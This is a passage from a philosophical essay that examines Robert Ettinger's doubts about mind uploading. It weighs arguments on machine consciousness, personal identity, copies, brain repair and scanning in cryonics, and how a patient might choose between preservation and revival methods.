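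A self circuit could still be a process spread over many regions, but then a researcher has to separate it from everything else the brain is doing. Robert Worden (2024), in *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness*, calls this the selection problem, the question of what distinguishes the neurons that create consciousness from those that don't. Showing that consciousness stops when something is removed isn't enough. Best mentions a system in the brainstem that keeps us awake, and consciousness stops without it. But the cortex needs that system much as it needs the heart, and no one thinks the heart is the seat of consciousness. Researchers would also have to show that the remaining candidate still produces feeling when something else replaces the supporting parts.

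Ettinger readily concedes that a machine could conceivably be conscious, so the self circuit is best read as whatever produces feeling in *us*. We will have to find out whether other materials can produce it too. Prisco's wording might seem to rule out an artificial self circuit, since a silicon chip contains no wetware, but treating that wording as a definition would settle the dispute by choice of words.

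### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

Defenders of uploading have a thought experiment that seems to let us find out. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a surgeon who simulates a small clump of your neurons and gives you a button that switches between the clump and the simulation. You press it, notice no difference, and let the surgeon remove the clump. The surgeon repeats this until the simulation has replaced your whole brain, without interrupting your train of thought.

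The button is a poor test of whether the simulation changes your experience. If the simulation sends the right signals to the rest of your brain, including the parts that control speech, you will say that you notice no difference, even if your experience has changed.

Chalmers has a more careful version:

1. For each part of the brain that matters, an artificial part can have exactly the same inputs and outputs.
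2. If engineers swap the parts one at a time, your behaviour stays the same throughout.
3. During the swaps, your consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as it was.
4. It won't vanish suddenly. If one swap made it vanish, engineers could replace that part in ten smaller pieces, and then divide those pieces again, until the loss of a single neuron or less switched off a whole mind. This is extremely unlikely.
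5. It won't fade gradually, because you would then be deeply out of touch with your own experience while your mind worked as well as ever.
6. So it stays, and a fully replaced brain is conscious.

An example makes the fading easier to judge. Best describes people with damage to the colour region of the visual cortex, who see in grey and remember bananas as grey, even bananas they saw before the injury. If a surgeon replaced your healthy colour region with a chip that sent out exactly the same signals, and chips couldn't feel, you would see a grey banana, sincerely call it yellow, pick out a yellow paint to match it, and believe that nothing had changed.

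Real patients with Anton syndrome make a similar mistake, insisting that they can see although brain damage has blinded them. But they also walk into furniture and make up explanations for it, so their thinking is plainly impaired as well as their sight. In Chalmers's case, only the experience is wrong. This makes fading hard to believe, though it doesn't show that fading is contradictory.

Ettinger's most direct objection is to the premise that exact substitutes are possible. He writes that the uploading thesis depends on the assumption that another medium can duplicate any organic process in the brain, and calls this assumption "nonsense". Practical difficulties give him some support. One researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute says that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole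 animal's behaviour.

But the paper tape makes this answer hard for him to defend. He grants there that a tape could give any response a person could, so he can hardly say that the brain's signals can't be imitated. Suppose instead that neurons do something besides signalling, such as producing a field, and that feeling depends on it. If the field also affects what neighbouring neurons do, an exact substitute has to reproduce those effects, and Chalmers's argument still applies. If the field affects only feeling, the substitute can leave it out, and the result is again a person who sees grey and says yellow. So Ettinger has to accept that fading is possible. He might not have minded, since he already believed in zombies and fading would gradually turn a person into one.

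Chalmers also predicts that partial uploads will persuade most people. If your sister behaves normally after part of her brain is replaced, he argues, you won't seriously think she has become a zombie. He is probably right about what people will believe, but Ettinger's complaint about Eliza was that people believe such things too easily.

### Theories that tie feeling to physical structure

*Virtual Immortality*, an essay from Closer To Truth, a broadcast series on science and philosophy, argues that the brain's complexity would only delay uploading. Whether uploading can work at all depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Two current theories would partly support Ettinger's position.

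Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause and effect. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far a system as a whole determines its own past and future states beyond what its parts determine separately. Roughly, Φ is the difference made by cutting the system in two where the cut matters least. Φ is zero for a system whose two halves never affect each other, and for one in which signals only run forwards.

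Φ depends on the hardware, not the program. In a 2024 paper, Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues compared a small network of on-off units with a simple computer that simulated it exactly. By the theory's measure, the computer was a set of small fragments with nothing like the network's structure. On this theory, a conventional computer could simulate your brain perfectly without having any experience like yours. This is Ettinger's zombie, derived from a theory instead of an intuition about paper. But the theory doesn't require nerve tissue, so a silicon chip with the brain's pattern of connections could be conscious.

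Integrated information theory faces an objection similar to the one about the paper tape. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that very simple arrangements of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that even a large, idle grid of such gates would be conscious. Anyone who rejects functionalism because a conscious tape is absurd should also have trouble accepting that the grid is conscious.

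Ettinger's advice to wait for the mechanism still looks reasonable. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* on an experiment with 256 people, designed with supporters of two rival theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as someone saw an image, but the researchers didn't find this. Global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image disappeared, and the researchers found little of it.

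The neuroscientist Anil Seth comes closer to Ettinger's view in a 2025 article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Seth thinks you can't separate a brain's activity from its material the way you can separate a program from the computer that runs it, because what a neuron does depends on how it keeps itself alive. Some neurons, for example, may fire partly to get rid of harmful by-products of their metabolism, which a silicon part would not produce. He also argues that brains evolved to regulate bodies, and that our most basic feelings, such as hunger, come from that regulation. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

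This is the positive reason for favouring nerve tissue that Ettinger never supplied, but it is incomplete. Bacteria also keep themselves alive, and few people think that bacteria feel. Feeling therefore requires something more than life, and that might turn out to be a kind of processing.

A functionalist can accept Seth's point about bodies but deny that the body has to be real. In the comments on the blog post *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), one participant agrees that human minds need a body but sees no reason why it couldn't be virtual, provided that it reproduces the relevant signals. If hunger consists of a low-energy signal and everything that signal makes you want and do, a simulated stomach can supply it. Seth would answer that a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything. This brings the two sides back to the difference between a thing and its description, and nobody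 yet has an experiment that would decide between their views.

### Acting before anyone knows

In an afterword for Alcor, de Wolf lists the view that the possibility of uploading is an empirical question among Ettinger's core positions. But de Wolf suspects that we may never be able to verify or disprove that a computer has feelings. If so, Ettinger's advice to reserve judgment would apply indefinitely.

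That strengthens Prisco's objection that a reasonable assumption is enough to act on, since a decision, unlike a belief, can't always be postponed. Prisco suspects that Ettinger was too protective of cryonics as the only practical way to survive until biological immortality arrives. Perhaps he was, but that would explain his attitude without showing that his arguments are wrong. Despite their disagreement, both men chose cryonics. Prisco belonged to the Cryonics Institute and intended to be frozen because he thought it was the best bet available.

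The choice is harder now that methods of preservation differ. In 2018 a technique that Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy developed won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections remained visible under an electron microscope. The technique uses a chemical fixative, which locks the proteins in place and makes it much harder to imagine reviving the tissue. It suits people who expect their brains to be scanned. In a 2017 article for Alcor's magazine, Alexandre Erler proposed a wager for people deciding under this kind of philosophical uncertainty, and argued for research aimed specifically at cryonics. Someone who shares Ettinger's doubts has an obvious reason to agree, because engineers could also scan a brain that medicine could revive, whereas a fixed brain is of little use unless uploads can feel. This reasoning fails if ordinary freezing damages the connections too badly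 for either revival or scanning to work.

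## Copies, identity and survival

Ettinger also doubted that an upload would be you, even if it could feel. Prisco reports that, on whether the one who wakes is you, he answered "definitely yes" for someone waking after surgery and "probably no" for an upload. In both cases, the person who wakes remembers your life and believes they are you, so neither memory nor belief can explain why his answers differ.

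### Ettinger's change of mind

Ettinger once thought that "there is really no such thing as individuality in any profound sense", as he concluded in a passage from the 1965 edition of *The Prospect of Immortality* that Hughes quotes in *The Future of Death*. He wrote there that identity is man-made and relative, as morality is. In his view, we have only degrees of identity, which we measure by whatever criteria suit the purpose.

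This view is convenient for cryonics because a patient revived with half their memories would still be the same person to some degree, and lawyers could settle the remaining questions. Hughes expects something like this to happen. A revived person with too little psychological continuity might legally count as someone new, so he suggests that cryonicists say in advance whether they would want to be revived on those terms.

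Ettinger wrote differently later in life. In *Youniverse* he calls it "patently absurd" to think that we persist "in some degree" wherever any information about us survives, even in our writings. That doesn't strictly contradict the early view, since someone who treats identity as a matter of degree can still hold that a biography preserves none of it. But "probably no" is an estimate of how likely something is to be true, which makes sense only if there is a fact to be right or wrong about. He doesn't explain the change in the late writings that Alcor printed. The early view would have fitted *Youniverse* badly, because a "me-first" ethics depends on a definite self.

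### The distant double

Ettinger stated his later position in a September 2010 message to the Cryonics Institute's mailing list. He argued that two things in different places can't be identical, because a difference in location always brings other differences, for example in the surrounding gravitational field. This applies even to two hydrogen atoms in the ground state, which some people call identical because they differ only in location. He concluded that if anyone has to ask whether A and B are identical, they aren't.

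He then imagined that someone exactly like you (B) exists by accident at a great distance from you (A) in space or time. He saw "no reason for the survival of B to imply the survival of A". The argument is especially persuasive when the distance is in time. If your double lived to a great age on another planet ten million years ago, that does not help you survive today.

In another message, which Biostasis' *Down with uploading* reproduces, Ettinger dismissed a principle often attributed to Leibniz, the identity of indiscernibles. It holds that if x and y have every property in common, they are one thing:

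∀F (Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y

Ettinger objected that the identity of indiscernibles expresses only a preference about the use of words, and that it is useless because we can always distinguish A from B. The first objection is mistaken. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black described a universe containing only two exactly similar iron spheres. Whatever is true of one is true of the other, yet there seem to be two of them. If Black is right, the principle is false, so it can't be a mere preference. The second objection is better, but uploaders don't need the principle, because they already know that a computer and a brain differ in place, weight and material.

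The gravity argument shows only that a copy is never *exactly like* you, and survival doesn't require exact likeness. You are very unlike the child in your first school photograph, but that child survived and became you. Even within a few hours, you change location and replace some of your atoms, so nobody would survive that long if such differences were enough to end a person.

The double is a better argument because it works even if the likeness is perfect. It refutes the claim that you survive wherever your pattern occurs. But an upload would have your memories because a scanner recorded them from you, not by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes the psychological view of survival as requiring chains of causal connections between memories, intentions and character traits, and the distant double has no such connection to you. Ettinger therefore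 still has to explain what continues from breakfast to lunch but not through a scanner.

### What continues in a frozen brain

What continues when a person survives can't be a particular set of atoms, since the body keeps replacing them. Yudkowsky goes further in *Timeless Identity*, arguing that in physics even electrons have no individual identities. But we can still follow a brain from one moment to the next, so what continues could be a particular brain.

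A thought experiment in Zuboff (1990) makes this harder. A researcher has two matching brains at opposite ends of a table, one of them yours, and instantly swaps a quarter of your brain with the same quarter of the other. Zuboff finds it natural to think that you stay where you were. If the researcher then swaps the remaining quarters one by one, you apparently still stay, although all your matter has moved to the other end. But if the researcher had carried your whole brain across in one go, you would apparently have moved with it. Both procedures leave the matter in the same arrangement, so anyone who accepts both verdicts must think that survival depends on how the arrangement came about.

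The self circuit, Ettinger's name for whatever produces and holds consciousness, may be what continues. But if it is a running process, surgery, which he treats as an easy case, becomes a difficult one. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who argues for uploading in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, describes an operation for aneurysms deep in the brain. Surgeons cool the patient to 10 °C and stop the heart for up to an hour, and all communication between neurons stops. They have used the method since the late 1950s, and hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives. If the self circuit were a process, each of these patients would have died during the operation, and the person who woke up would have been someone else.

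Cryonics depends even more on this point, since almost nothing happens in a brain at −196 °C. The self circuit must therefore be a structure that can stop and start again, or at least depend on one. Many cryonicists already think this way. In *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?*, Mike Darwin equates personal identity with memory and personality, and wants people to choose a preservation method by whether it keeps the biochemical and structural basis of both. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and their strength. That supports the idea that memories can outlast a pause in activity.

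This makes Ettinger's position coherent. A clock that stops and restarts is still the same clock, even though a new one built from its drawings would not be. But the self circuit adds nothing to this answer, because Ettinger could simply have said that you survive if your original brain does.

### Scan and rebuild

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher on Alcor's board, has proposed a method of revival that separates Ettinger's two doubts. Alcor (2018) published the proposal, which relies on machines that nobody can build yet:

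1. An array of tiny probes records the position and type of every atom on the exposed surface of a frozen brain.
2. A computer stores several copies of the record. Only then does the machine remove that layer and start on the next. At about a millimetre a day, a whole brain takes roughly 100 days, and at the end nothing is left of it.
3. Software works out what the brain was like before the damage.
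4. A sort of 3D printer for atoms builds the repaired brain at low temperature, and the medical team warms it quickly.

The result is a living human brain, so there is no special reason to doubt that it feels, but it may not be the patient's. A forum post called *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* accepts that a copy would be conscious, but says that the original consciousness ends with the original brain, whether or not a copy exists. The philosopher Alex Byrne compares a copy to the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas, which wouldn't become the Eiffel Tower if someone demolished the one in Paris.

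For less damaged brains, Merkle proposes repairing the original. Robots about two thousandths of a millimetre wide would tunnel in through the blood vessels and prepare tissue in good condition for warming and further repair. Even this conservative method involves scanning badly damaged tissue and rebuilding it on the spot. If the robots rebuilt 2% of your brain, hardly anyone would say that you had died. But they might have to rebuild 40%, or 90%, and no percentage stands out as the point at which you stop existing. In 1965 Ettinger could have said that you survive to a degree, but he later needed a yes-or-no answer.

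Repairing the original brain might also bring back less of the patient than building a new one from a scan. Merkle points out that a badly damaged brain gets worse as soon as it is warm, because the contents of its cells leak through ruptured membranes. A computer can work on a scan for as long as necessary. A patient could therefore have to choose between the original brain with many memories missing and a new brain with nearly all of them. Merkle expects that some patients will refuse a destructive scan even if that means they never wake up.

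### The case for the pattern

Hayworth would choose the memories. He distinguishes your "point-of-view self", whatever you are experiencing now, from your "memory self", the facts, episodes, skills and habits stored in your brain's wiring. He argues that there is no special quality of "being me" present at every moment, so people need not fear that uploading would lose it. In his view, your experience when you are happy is more like another person's happiness than like your own sadness.

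The point-of-view self can also miss large losses. If you had a stroke while hiking alone and lost the ability to understand speech, you might not notice until someone spoke to you. Hayworth compares the feeling that your whole past is always with you to the feeling that you see everything in front of you sharply. You see sharply only in a patch about twice the width of your thumbnail at arm's length, but you can look at any other part of the scene whenever you want. Hayworth concludes that only the memory self is unique to you and that a computer could copy it.

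I find this convincing as an account of what a moment of experience contains, but it doesn't resolve the case of the distant double. Two people can have headaches that feel exactly alike, yet aspirin given to one does nothing for the other. Hayworth also concedes that science can't settle which self you should identify with. He offers the memory self, which uploading would save, and the point-of-view self, which he thinks everyone shares. He leaves out the option of identifying with one particular brain.

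In Hayworth's main thought experiment, a man called John is about to step into a perfect copying machine. A researcher tells him that one of the two resulting Johns will be pricked with a pin, and asks him which it should be. John says it makes no difference. After the copying, the researcher picks John A, who is afraid, while John B is visibly relieved. Hayworth calls this illogical, because he sees no physical reason for John A to care more about himself in ten minutes than about John B.

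But John A has a physical reason to be afraid. The nerves in his arm lead to his brain, so he is the one who will feel the pin. John's earlier indifference is what needs a defence. Ettinger's reasoning implies that John should have asked for the pin to go to the copy. Hayworth can fairly ask why that matters so much, when neither man can tell afterwards which of them is the original.

Prisco considered a similar case, in which somebody runs two copies of one mind. Asked which copy continues the original, he answered "Both" and saw no big philosophical problem. Taken literally, his answer does raise a problem, because if the original is both copy A and copy B, then A and B are the same person, yet A could die while B lives.

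The philosopher Mark Walker offered a solution in a 2011 paper on uploading that distinguished the individual, or token, from the type. *Moby-Dick* is a type, and the paperback on your shelf is a token of it. Burning the paperback destroys that copy, but the novel survives. Walker argues that uploading saves the type and loses the individual, and that even the individual may have good reason to think this worthwhile. On this view, both of Prisco's copies are you in the sense that they are the same type, and Ettinger is still right that the individual who went into the scanner is gone.

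Perry goes further in *Forever for All*, holding that exact replicas are the same person in more than one place. He can therefore accept that you would live on in your distant double. He even hopes to bring back people who were never frozen, by building replicas and guessing the lost details. His view is consistent, but it implies that you would survive without being frozen if your doubles exist elsewhere, as he thinks likely, which is an odd result for a committed cryonicist.

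Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher, rejected all such hopes in 2012. He thought scanning and emulation might well be feasible, but that it was wrong to describe them as "transferring" a mind. A scanner measures a brain and a computer builds something similar, but nothing passes from one to the other. Hopkins argued that uploaders who imagine the mind moving are treating it as a soul, so their own accusation of dualism applies to them. This is a good objection to the word "transfer". Walker avoids the word because he doesn't think anything passes from the original to the copy, just as nothing passes from the first printing of *Moby-Dick* to the second.

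### Fast and slow replacement

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. The pessimistic one starts with a scanner that leaves your brain unharmed. You get up from the chair and the upload starts running, so the upload is evidently someone else. Destroying your brain during the scan wouldn't have changed who the upload was, so a destructive upload isn't you either.

The optimistic argument starts by supposing that engineers gradually replace your brain, 1% each month, with artificial parts that work the same way. You survive the first month, and no later month seems more dangerous than the first, so after 100 months you are still there with an entirely artificial brain. If speed makes no difference, you would also survive having your whole brain replaced at once.

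Each argument has a step that someone can reject. Robert Nozick held that a person continues as whoever is their closest continuer, so destroying the original can change who the upload is. Against the optimist, a hundred harmless steps can add up to a harmful change, just as losing one hair at a time can lead to baldness. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but less sure about sudden uploading.

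Gradual replacement is reassuring largely because your thinking never stops. A frozen brain isn't thinking, so the patient would notice no difference whether robots replaced it 1% at a time or all at once. This makes it difficult for a cryonicist to accept extensive repair of the original brain and still reject scan-and-rebuild. The remaining difference is that in gradual replacement, some of the old brain is present when each new part goes in. Someone who follows Ettinger has to believe that this is what matters, even when the old parts are doing nothing.

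### Choosing without knowing

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that you should refuse to upload even if you think it would probably work. He reasoned that a failed upload would kill you, while a successful one would benefit you less than you might think, because a civilisation able to upload people will probably also be able to keep their bodies healthy for a very long time. Neil Levy replied that a rule against doing anything that might kill you would forbid far too much, including crossing the road.

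The sizes of the risk and the gain therefore matter. Let p be the chance that the upload is conscious and is you, U the value to you of life as an upload, and B the value of the biological life you would give up. If only your own survival counts, uploading makes sense when

pU > B

With the illustrative one-in-four chance from earlier, life as an upload would have to be worth more than four times the life you gave up. That is a demanding condition for a healthy person with centuries of good medicine ahead. Someone who will otherwise die this week has little life left to give up, so B is close to zero and almost any chance is worth taking, unless the upload's life might be worse than death.

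Cryonics patients are in between, because their original brains might still be repairable. If the chance of that is q, the comparison becomes pU > qB, and if the two lives would be equally good, the patient should choose the method more likely to work. De Wolf, summarising Erler's wager in the same issue of Alcor's magazine, says that repairing the original brain gives survival whichever philosophical view is true, but that holds only if the repair succeeds. If the brain is badly damaged, q could be very small, and even someone who shares most of Ettinger's doubts might prefer the scan.

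Patients can make different choices for different circumstances. Alcor lets its members record how they would like to be revived, and Merkle expects some to accept a destructive scan only if there is no other option. Nobody can undo a destructive scan, but as long as someone keeps the brain frozen, it may still be possible to use better repair methods later.
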